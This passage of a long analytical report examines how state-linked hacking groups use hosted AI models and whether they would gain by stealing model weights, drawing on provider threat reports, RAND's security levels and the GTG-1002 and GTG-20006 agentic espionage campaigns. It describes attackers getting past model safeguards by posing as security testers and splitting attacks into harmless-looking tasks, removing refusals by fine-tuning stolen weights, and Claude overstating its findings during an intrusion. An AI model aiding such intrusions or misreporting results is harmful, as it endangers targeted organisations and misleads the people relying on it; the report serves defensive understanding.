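# What state hackers' use of commercial AI models implies about demand for stolen model weights

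## What would a state gain by holding a model's weights instead of renting access?

Large language models are programs that write text and computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. The most capable at any given time, which the industry calls frontier models, include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. They run on servers that the developers own or lease, and customers reach them over the internet. Since 2024 the developers have published accounts of customers who turned out to be state-linked hacking groups, meaning those that investigators believe a government employs, contracts or tolerates. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift among attackers from early trials to "industrial-scale application of generative models". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that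 used Claude at every stage of its operations and whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage.

Security researchers also warn that states may try to steal the models themselves. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes Google's analysts, who count AI assets "from model weights to cloud compute quotas" among the high-value targets of espionage and extortion. A group that can already use a frontier model for the price of a subscription seems to have little reason to attempt a difficult theft, unless possessing the weights would add enough to the access it already has.

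### Weights, hosted models and self-hosted models

A language model answers a request by doing a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers used in those calculations. Developers set them by training the model, which means running it over enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output improves. Training is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The finished weights are stored in a file, and a copy of that file works as well as the original.

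According to RAND, whoever holds the file also needs computing power for inference and the model's architecture to use it. Inference means running a finished model, and it costs far less than training. The architecture is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the file.

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers. Customers send requests through a chat window or an application programming interface (API) and get back only the output. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log it, refuse it or close the account. A self-hosted model runs on hardware its user controls, so no provider sees the requests, but the user needs a copy of the weights. Some developers, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, publish weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.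 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their best models, so a state that wanted to self-host one would have to steal the weights or find a leaked copy.

### Holding and renting, from a hacking unit's side

For an espionage service, the main gain would probably be secrecy. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organisations that the Russian group had targeted, planned against or scanned. They also found that the group had exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components, and they recorded one operator's alias. Anthropic shares such findings with authorities and other companies where it sees fit. A spy agency that rents a foreign model therefore leaves a record of its operation on an adversary's servers, where the provider's staff may read it.

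A renter can use a relay to hide its identity, but this does much less to hide its targets. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes a grey market of relay services, or "transfer stations", that pass requests to American models and obscure their origin. The customers it describes are AI companies that want to copy the models' abilities. The agencies do not accuse hacking units of anything in the advisory, but a relay would work for hackers too. The provider still has to receive the text of each request in readable form, which can reveal the targets, and the relay's operator may be able to read it too.

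Self-hosting removes the provider, the one observer who could watch the attacker's planning. In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues that Chinese groups' turn to DeepSeek and other open models affects who can "see" the attacker, because the companies behind those models do not report criminal use. The victims' own logs remain, as do the records of the networks that the attack crossed.

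Avoiding refusals is a somewhat smaller gain than one might expect, because state-linked groups have already got a good deal of work out of hosted models. Providers train their models to decline harmful requests and use separate programs, called classifiers, to screen requests and answers. Lee recounts an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 in which the attackers got past a model's safeguards by passing the operation off as authorised security testing. Dream, the Israeli firm that investigated, could not determine which model they had used. Such a pretext may work one day and fail the next, and an automated attack that depends on it can stall halfway through. A state that held the weights would therefore gain reliability, even if it already got most of what it asked for from a hosted model.

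A state would gain more from holding the weights of the most capable models. Every cyber case that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and it says that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have worked, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. If the safeguards worked, a state that rents access can't use the abilities an attacker would want most, but a state that stole the weights could.

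A state that holds a model's weights can change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, can teach a model new skills or train it to stop refusing requests. Many safeguards are in the weights or in layers closely tied to them, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, so whoever has the weights could strip those safeguards and pass an unrestricted version on to others. The provider's classifiers, logs and identity checks run on its own systems, so they would not come with the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief has none of a developer's commercial, legal or reputational reasons to keep safeguards in place. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the customer must upload the training examples, which for a hacking unit might include its own unpublished tools.

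A state that rents access also risks losing the model in the middle of an operation. Anthropic says that it disrupted the activity in each of its cases. The Russian group had a lot to lose from this, because it had built workflows in which software agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and kept rebuilding the malware until it went undetected. Closing the account behind such a loop stops it until the operators move it to another account or model. The time a renter has before this happens varies. In a criminal case from the same set, an attacker worked for roughly three weeks on an API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's account) stolen from another organisation. Outsiders can't switch off a self-hosted copy without attacking the machines it runs on.

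Usage limits inconvenience renters more than they stop them. Providers cap how much each account may use, but Chinese AI companies get round the caps by spreading requests over pools of premium accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), which summarizes the agencies' advisory. Heavy use still attracts attention. The warning signs that the agencies list include uninterrupted traffic around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and a swarm of hacking agents could easily produce both. The agencies also advise providers to send suspected copiers to a weaker model, or to limit the depth of its reasoning, without telling them. Nothing technical would stop a provider from doing the same to a suspected hacker, so a renter can never be quite sure which model is answering. Holding the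 weights would remove that uncertainty.

Renting, however, gives a state easier access to later versions, because a customer gets each new model when the provider releases it. A thief has to steal again to keep up. But a provider can also withdraw a model that a customer depends on. Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, and Mistral (2024) lists its retirement date as March 2025, eight months later. For its successor, Large 3, released in December 2025, Mistral (2025) lists a deprecation date of 31 October 2026. Mistral publishes the weights of these models, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them, and a thief could do the same with a closed model's stolen weights.

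### What the hardware takes

A renter leaves the hardware to the provider. A holder has to find it himself, and the least he needs follows from a simple product:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The developers of the leading closed models do not disclose how large they are, so a large open-weight model has to serve as a proxy. Mistral (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters, in this case 52 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computation but little memory. The whole model normally has to stay loaded because the next token may use different parameters.

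At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.05 terabytes. NVIDIA lists 141 gigabytes of memory for its H200, an accelerator chip made for this sort of work, and servers hold up to eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. Loading the weights would leave 78 gigabytes, about 7 per cent, mainly for the intermediate results the model stores for all the text it is handling. These results take up more memory as requests get longer and as the model handles more of them at once. One server could therefore load the model, but it would have too little memory left to run many agents with long histories.

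Mistral's own figures for an older model give an idea of a more comfortable margin. Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, which makes 246 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Mistral puts the requirement at about 297 gigabytes, roughly a fifth more. The same allowance for Large 4 gives the following:

| Bytes per parameter | Weights alone | With a fifth added | Servers of eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
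| 2 | 2.10 TB | 2.52 TB | 3 |
| 1 | 1.05 TB | 1.26 TB | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 TB | 0.63 TB | 1 |

The bottom row represents compression to four bits per parameter, which is common practice. Mistral released a compressed version of the 675-billion-parameter Large 3 that runs on a single server with eight A100 or H100 chips, both older than the H200. Compression can reduce precision somewhat. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* recommends the one-byte version for fine-tuning, which a thief might do to remove the model's refusals. Full fine-tuning also takes several times as much memory as running the model, although methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need less.

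A closed frontier model may well be larger. If it had five trillion parameters, the same calculation at one byte per parameter would give six servers with 48 accelerators. The accelerators would draw about 34 kilowatts at the H200's maximum of 700 watts per chip. This would be a modest purchase for a national intelligence agency, though a serious one for a criminal gang. Serving thousands of agents at once would take many times more hardware.

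Renting does not cost much either. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens of input and $2.10 per million tokens of output for Large 4, so a unit that used a billion of each would pay $2,800. Closed frontier models may cost more, but a state would hardly steal weights to save its hackers the fees. Any financial motive would come from avoiding the entire cost of training a model.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

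Most discussion of how hard weights are to steal uses a scale from a 2024 RAND report, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors based largely on interviews with security experts and AI company staff. They sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5) by the attacks a system at that level can probably withstand.

| Attack class | Typical operations | Matching defence |
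|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5 |

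The classes describe operations, so the same government can appear in several rows. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The scale has stayed in use since. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) takes its name and goal from the top level and begins with the measures that need years of planning, such as building facilities. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five attacker classes to the theft of research ideas.

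RAND holds that the more harm a model could do in the wrong hands, the stronger the case for guarding its weights, though it does not prescribe a security level for any particular model. It sees potential for misuse in cybersecurity, among other fields. As long as a model that can break into networks stays on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for attacks and cut off the attackers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without those controls, and RAND considers the barrier to unrestricted misuse low at that point. A developer who relies on monitoring to make a dangerous ability safe to sell therefore also relies on the security of the weights.

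### Demand for weights and appetite for AI tools

From here on, "demand for weights" means how much expense, effort and risk a state would accept to obtain a model's weights when it could achieve the same end by other means. A unit that uses Claude every day has shown that it finds AI useful, but not what it would give up to own Claude, because it could instead rent access under a false name, run an open-weight model, or use a model trained on Claude's answers. Stolen weights are worth only what they add to the best of these alternatives. An open-weight model on the unit's own servers already provides secrecy, freedom from refusals and protection against a ban, so the unit would mainly gain a more capable model by stealing weights. How much more capable depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

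The resources needed to steal the weights are harder to estimate. In RAND's terms, a state might get them from a poorly guarded developer with one of the hundred or so standard operations it runs each year. A well-guarded developer could force it to use one of its few top-priority operations, leaving one fewer for other targets. RAND also warns against giving too much weight to the total resources an attack requires, because states keep tools and access from earlier work, and using them against one more victim can take little extra.

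Other people in a government besides its hackers might also want the weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in accelerator memory, a competitor with stolen weights could reuse, fine-tune or sell the model at negligible marginal cost, although the hardware costs described above qualify that claim. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase years of a country's technological lead. A ministry that wanted its domestic AI companies to catch up might order a theft even if its hacking units were content with rented accounts and had never asked for the weights.

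## What tasks have state-linked hackers given to hosted models?

The providers' reports are the most direct evidence of what hacking units want from AI, because they draw on the units' actual requests. Microsoft and OpenAI published the first detailed reports on 14 February 2024, after closing accounts they tied to five state-linked groups. OpenAI listed each group's requests in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, and Microsoft added detail from its own tracking in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*.

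### Five groups in February 2024

Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft ties to Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. It also asked for help with scripts, which are short programs that automate routine tasks.

North Korea's Emerald Sleet used hosted models to look for experts and organisations working on defence in the Asia-Pacific region. It also used them to draft text suitable for phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. It got help with basic scripts and asked about publicly known vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker can use.

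Iran's Crimson Sandstorm used hosted models to support app and web development, write phishing text and research how malware might escape detection. In one phishing email, the group posed as an international development agency.

The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, debugged code, generated scripts and produced text that OpenAI thought was probably for phishing. Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, looked up public information about intelligence agencies and other hacking groups, and asked how to hide a running program on a computer. Microsoft also saw it ask for help with code that seemed to have a malicious purpose, but the model refused.

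Neither company thought the groups had gained much. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with its earlier tests, in which GPT-4 added only a little to what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools. Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored, and no especially novel techniques. Apart from the phishing and the questions about concealment, most of these requests could have come from an ordinary technical employee.

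### Efficiency gains in 2025

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, which Google published in January 2025, covered many more groups and reached a similar conclusion. Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini, using it to research defence organisations and vulnerabilities and to write material for their campaigns. Chinese groups asked for help with reconnaissance, coding and getting deeper into networks they had already entered. North Korean operators drafted cover letters and researched jobs, which fits the country's practice of placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. Russian groups made little use of Gemini, mostly for coding tasks such as converting published malware into another programming language. Google Threat Intelligence Group later said the January findings showed productivity gains rather than novel capabilities.

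In June 2025 OpenAI reported on accounts it linked to two Chinese groups, APT5 and APT15. Some operators researched organisations and technical topics, edited scripts and fixed system settings. Others wanted help with running Linux machines, writing software and setting up infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with a group the security firm Volexity calls UTA0388. The address used to register at least one of the ChatGPT accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor sector, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

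These operators had ChatGPT write short, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese from invented academics and conference organisers. They asked it to adjust the tone or swap in regional terms, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. They also wanted help with command and control, the channel through which an attacker sends orders to malware on a victim's machine. They discussed several details of encrypting that channel, then protected it with a simple, fixed key. OpenAI considered them technically competent but unsophisticated.

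The operators of a second cluster of accounts worked in Korean. Their activity overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described. OpenAI found this consistent with what researchers know of North Korean groups but did not itself attribute the accounts. The operators seemed to use each account for a separate task, such as converting a Chrome browser extension for Safari or setting up a private network on a Windows server. Across the cluster, they drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency and worked on code to extract passwords saved in browsers. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs used in the campaign Trellix described.

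OpenAI did not find in either case that the model had given the operators a novel offensive capability. Its models refused plainly malicious requests, and the remaining requests were mostly for work that could be innocent, such as debugging, translation and building a website. The Chinese operators seemed to want "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". By then, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, although some of these were involved in scams or propaganda rather than hacking.

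However, OpenAI's finding of "no novel capability" is narrow. OpenAI tested whether the operators could have got the same help from public sources. A model that saved a team a week of searching and debugging would still count as providing no novel capability, though the operators would presumably value the time saved. Still, the finding suggests that tasks like these create little demand for stolen weights.

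Google reported in November 2025 that groups from North Korea, Iran and China were trying to use AI at stages of their attacks from reconnaissance and phishing to data exfiltration. Google had also begun to find malware that queries a model while running, which was a new use of AI. But most of the state groups named in Google's next report were still using Gemini as an assistant.

### Named groups and their errands

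The next report, from February 2026, covers the last quarter of 2025. By then, Google Threat Intelligence Group had begun to see direct and indirect links between what groups asked Gemini and what they did afterwards. Temp.HEX, a Chinese group also known as Mustang Panda, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google saw no direct targeting as a result, but Temp.HEX soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign.

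The North Korean group UNC2970 poses as a corporate recruiter to reach people in the defence industry. It asked Gemini about major defence and security companies, their technical roles and what those roles pay. A real recruiter would look up the same things, and Google says this kind of research is hard to tell from ordinary professional work.

Iran's APT42 used Gemini for almost every kind of task that the providers have described. It used the model to look for official email addresses, research potential business partners to have a credible reason to write to someone, and translate into and out of local languages. It also gave Gemini a target's biography to work out which invented persona might get a reply. The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026) also lists technical work on a program to collect data from Google Maps, a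 system for managing SIM cards, and research into a known flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR.

Three Chinese groups used Gemini mostly for technical work. APT41 repeatedly pasted in the instructions for open-source tools and asked what the tools were for. It also had Gemini debug code that exploits vulnerabilities. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. It also tried to build an AI tool for auditing source code, but Gemini did not comply with requests for capabilities that broke Google's rules. APT31 posed as a security researcher and had Gemini analyse ways of attacking specific targets in the United States.

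Google wrote that language models had become "essential tools" for government-backed groups' technical research, targeting and phishing, but that it had not seen these groups achieve breakthrough capabilities. These findings are consistent, since search engines are also essential to these groups even though no intelligence service needs to own one.

### Vulnerability research in May 2026

The May 2026 tracker describes work more central to an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted that groups associated with China and North Korea were particularly interested in vulnerability research.

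UNC2814, a group with suspected links to China, told Gemini to act as a security expert and lied about its purpose. The group was studying embedded devices, small computers built into other equipment. It examined the firmware in TP-Link devices and implementations of the Odette File Transfer Protocol, a standard for exchanging files between businesses. It was looking for flaws in a router that would let an outsider run code without logging in. A flaw like this that the manufacturer doesn't know about can give a spy a way into every network that uses the device. Google does not report that the group found one.

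APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, called CVEs, and check proof-of-concept exploits, which are code meant to show that a flaw can be used. An analyst doing this by hand would have to read each entry, identify the affected software versions, obtain the code and test whether it works, which published code often doesn't. Google concluded that automating this work gave APT45 a more robust arsenal, which would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

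This is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in October 2025. The model let APT45 do far more of the work than its staff could probably have managed, although the group could have found each flaw and each piece of code elsewhere. The task requires a model that reads code reliably and is cheap to run thousands of times, which is less demanding than discovering an unknown flaw.

In the third case, APT27, a Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up development of an application for managing a fleet of devices. Google thinks the application was probably for an operational relay box network, a chain of routers and other devices through which attackers pass their traffic to hide where it comes from. Google based this on two details in the code. The application had a fixed maximum of three hops, while a commercial privacy service normally uses one. It also supported mobile Wi-Fi units and routers, which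 suggests the group wanted its traffic to seem to come from ordinary household connections. Without those details, the program would look much like something a telecoms company might write to keep track of its equipment.

Threat actors also found a way to improve a hosted model at a specialised task without changing its weights. Google saw them experiment with an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that contains knowledge from more than 85,000 vulnerability cases collected by the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. The model processes this material together with the code it is examining, which can help it detect logic errors it might otherwise miss. Fine-tuning stolen weights might achieve more, but the add-on gives users of a hosted model some of the same benefit.

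Google's May report also examines CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two families of malware that suspected Russian operators had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code that a model seems to have written as camouflage. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving status 32 times, only to look like an administrative program. CANFAIL has comments that identify which blocks of code are never used. This evidence suggests the use of a language model but doesn't show which one, so the malware's developers may have used a hosted model or one of their own.

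The most original result in the report came from criminals. Google found their exploit for a previously unknown flaw and was highly confident that a model had helped them discover the flaw and write the exploit. It did not believe the model was Gemini.

### OpenAI's reports of 2026

OpenAI's reports in 2026 have moved towards scams and propaganda. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes no case study of network intrusion by a state-linked group. The closest case involved a small set of accounts, probably Chinese, whose users asked for information about Americans, the locations of federal buildings and guidance on face-swapping software, and drafted emails to state-level officials and policy analysts.

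The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The status reports also described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that used locally installed AI models, especially Chinese ones. This was an influence operation, so it is only indirect evidence about hackers, but the refusal does not seem to have hindered the operators much.

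OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two more Chinese campaigns. The operators generated comments and cartoons about electricity prices and tariffs, and one group wanted code to automate logins to social media accounts. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs because OpenAI does not offer its service in China. OpenAI could not determine why they used ChatGPT when Chinese models were available. They may have thought ChatGPT wrote better English, or they may have been used to it.

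### Microsoft and Google in autumn 2026

Google published another tracker on 8 September 2026. According to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous*, the Chinese espionage group BASIN CASTLE used language models for tasks from researching its targets to solving problems during an intrusion. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a second Chinese group, which Google did not name. This group used a program called CC Switch to send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It asked for exploit scripts, phishing lures and help with errors as part of an attempt to automate its attacks.

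APT42 appears again in the September tracker. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report, says the Iranian group was still using models to gather public information and write phishing messages. It had also begun using them to develop attack infrastructure and to try to reverse-engineer software licensing algorithms, which means working out from a finished program how it checks a licence. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity".

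Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report followed at the start of October. It is useful as a check because Microsoft sees attacks on its customers as well as the use of AI services. The edition from Microsoft (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) summarises what it found for three countries:

- Some Chinese state groups use AI tools to look for vulnerabilities or for tips on exploiting them.
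- Russian groups have had AI write code and tools for them, which adds to the scale and speed of their operations.
- North Korea has increased its use. Its false IT workers use AI to develop personas, to deceive people and to keep their access, while other groups use it to create malware and manage infrastructure.

Microsoft's researchers did not consider any of the AI uses they had seen to be new methods of attack. The immediate problem for defenders was "the quantitative increase in the scale and speed of attacks", according to a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026). Over the previous six months, however, Microsoft had seen AI systems move from assisting attackers to directing parts of some operations, according to Adnkronos' *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina*. The most sophisticated intrusions still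 needed a lot of human work.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next tracker on 16 November 2026. Most of the news in it concerns frameworks that run attacks with little human help, but Hultquist's comment on it was similar to Microsoft's. He said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

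NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation for why models do so well with known flaws. When a developer publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and read the release notes, so the model has little material to search. Looking for an unknown flaw means analysing far more.

### Tasks by country and year

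The table lists the cases above that concern a single group or cluster, sorted by the year the provider published them. A cross means the group asked for that kind of help, whether or not the model gave it. Scripting includes general programming and troubleshooting, vulnerability research includes work on exploits, and malware includes questions about concealing it.

| Country | Year | Group | Reconnaissance | Phishing | Scripting | Vulnerability research | Malware |
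|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2024 | Charcoal Typhoon | x | x | x | | |
| China | 2024 | Salmon Typhoon | x | | x | | x |
| China | 2025 | APT5 and APT15 | x | | x | | |
| China | 2025 | Cluster overlapping with UTA0388 | x | x | x | | x |
| China | 2026 | Temp.HEX | x | | | | |
| China | 2026 | APT31 | | | | x | |
| China | 2026 | APT41 | | | x | x | x |
| China | 2026 | UNC795 | | | x | x | x |
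| China | 2026 | UNC2814 | | | | x | |
| China | 2026 | APT27 | | | x | | |
| China | 2026 | BASIN CASTLE | x | | x | | |
| China | 2026 | Unnamed group using CC Switch | | x | x | x | |
| Iran | 2024 | Crimson Sandstorm | | x | x | | x |
| Iran | 2026 | APT42 | x | x | x | x | x |
| North Korea | 2024 | Emerald Sleet | x | x | x | x | |
| North Korea | 2025 | Korean-language cluster (not formally attributed) | | x | x | | x |
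| North Korea | 2026 | UNC2970 | x | | | | |
| North Korea | 2026 | APT45 | | | | x | |
| Russia | 2024 | Forest Blizzard | x | | x | | |
| Russia | 2026 | Suspected operators of CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | | | | | x |

Vulnerability research grew the most. In 2024, one of the five groups asked about it, to understand flaws that were already public. In 2026, seven of twelve groups did, and their work included auditing firmware and checking thousands of exploits. Providers choose which cases to publish, so these proportions are only a rough guide. But Google and Microsoft both describe Chinese groups using AI for vulnerability research, and Google also describes North Korean groups doing so.

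The apparent fall in phishing, from three groups out of five to two out of twelve, is probably an effect of how Google writes its reports. Google tends to describe a group by its most notable activity, and well-written phishing emails are no longer notable. Help Net Security reports that phishing began 23 per cent of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Attacks on public-facing applications, the kind that vulnerability research makes possible, rose from 15 to 24 per cent. These figures include attacks by criminals, and Microsoft's data do not isolate AI's role.

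State-linked hackers have consistently asked models for programming help, and their requests have become more ambitious. In 2024 groups wanted scripts. By 2026 APT27 was building an application to run a covert network, and a Chinese group had tried to get Gemini to design an automated system for breaking into networks. Help Net Security reports that the group got no further than trying to build the system.

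### How much of this needs a frontier model?

Most of these tasks do not seem to need the best model available. In 2024, the groups used the models of the time for research, translation, scripts and phishing, and anyone can now download open-weight models that outperform the GPT-4 of that period. Even at directing a complex attack, a much harder task, Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are seven months behind closed ones, according to Help Net Security.

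The groups do not seem attached to any one provider. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI banned in 2025 had asked ChatGPT how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, although OpenAI could not confirm that they went ahead. The group with CC Switch could choose among three American companies' models. This suggests a broad and routine demand for AI help, which a unit can meet with whichever competent model is convenient.

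The search for unknown vulnerabilities may be an exception. Google Threat Intelligence Group finds that frontier models excel at spotting errors in a program's logic that conventional scanning tools miss, so a group like UNC2814 might get more from a better model. In the published cases, though, UNC2814 searched for those flaws with a model Google already sold.

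## How much of an intrusion has a hosted model carried out for a state?

In most of the cases above, a person asked a model for help and then carried out the attack by hand. From the autumn of 2025, investigators also found groups that let a model act directly on victims' networks. These groups use an agent framework, software that gives a model a goal and a set of tools. The model chooses a command, the framework runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes the job or a person steps in. A group that works this way loses more when a provider closes its account, which could give a state a reason to want a model that no provider can cut off.

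### GTG-1002: a Chinese campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

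Their framework used Claude Code and broke each attack into small technical jobs for separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and gave Claude the cover story |
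| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and catalogued hundreds of services | Gave general direction |
| Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, and reported its findings | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and keys and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the haul and authorised its use on sensitive systems |
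| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

The operators sometimes spent only minutes on tasks that took Claude hours. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

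The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source programs that professional security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The software it built itself was mostly for connecting these programs to Claude and keeping track of each attack.

Claude also overstated its results. It listed passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all of its output. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its investigators confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the 30 or so targets.

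Over ten days, the company mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. The evidence suggested that the group had already passed its access to the victims' networks to other teams. If so, the bans would not have removed those teams from the networks.

### How reliable is the figure of 80 to 90 per cent?

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the technical work in the attacks, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests and carried out several operations per second, far too many for a person typing. Claude also took in much more data than it put out, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

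These observations are good evidence of automation, but they do not lead to a particular percentage. The result depends on the unit of work, which Anthropic does not define. One possible unit is time:

human share = human time ÷ (human time + model time)

In the example of the exploited flaw, the human share of the time is between 1 per cent (two minutes against the model's four hours) and 14 per cent (ten minutes against one hour). The database example gives almost the same range. People made nearly all the decisions to go further into a network, so counting those instead would give the opposite result. Some human work would also have left no trace on the provider's servers, such as building the framework, choosing targets and checking whether a stolen password worked. People therefore probably did more than the estimate suggests.

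Outsiders can't check much of the account. The company named no victims and published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records). It also gave little evidence for attributing the campaign to China. Its September 2026 report, which includes indicators for several newer cases, calls the November 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", a more cautious description than the company first gave.

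Anthropic partly answers doubts about the autonomy figure in the same report. It writes that people still make the decisions that matter most to them, such as whom to attack. It also treats autonomy and harm as separate questions, because a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Rohit Nambiar, of Google's threat intelligence group, had seen no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. This is consistent with the account of GTG-1002, whose operators had to approve each major step. Google's report of 16 November 2026 then described a case without such approvals. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), an exposed server held a framework that compared web applications before and after a security update, found the flaw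 that the update fixed, and wrote and launched an exploit. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, attributes the operation to Russian speakers, but nothing published ties them to a state.

### GTG-20006: Russian espionage with people choosing the targets

A Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude at every stage of its work but divided the labour differently. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic does not say that the two groups are the same. One operator spoke Russian, and the targets and methods fit Russian state espionage.

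At the start of an operation, Claude identified the email and remote-access systems that potential victims used and gathered public information for target lists. Automated workflows then registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Once the group was inside a network, Claude ran commands, collected passwords and moved from machine to machine under the operator's direction. It also organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in.

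People intervened mainly to improve the written instructions that drove these workflows, and they made each targeting decision themselves. Anthropic does not estimate the model's share of the work. It places the case in the middle of its range of autonomy, below cases in which agents attacked several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision.

GTG-20006 nevertheless has more to show for its work than the published results of GTG-1002:

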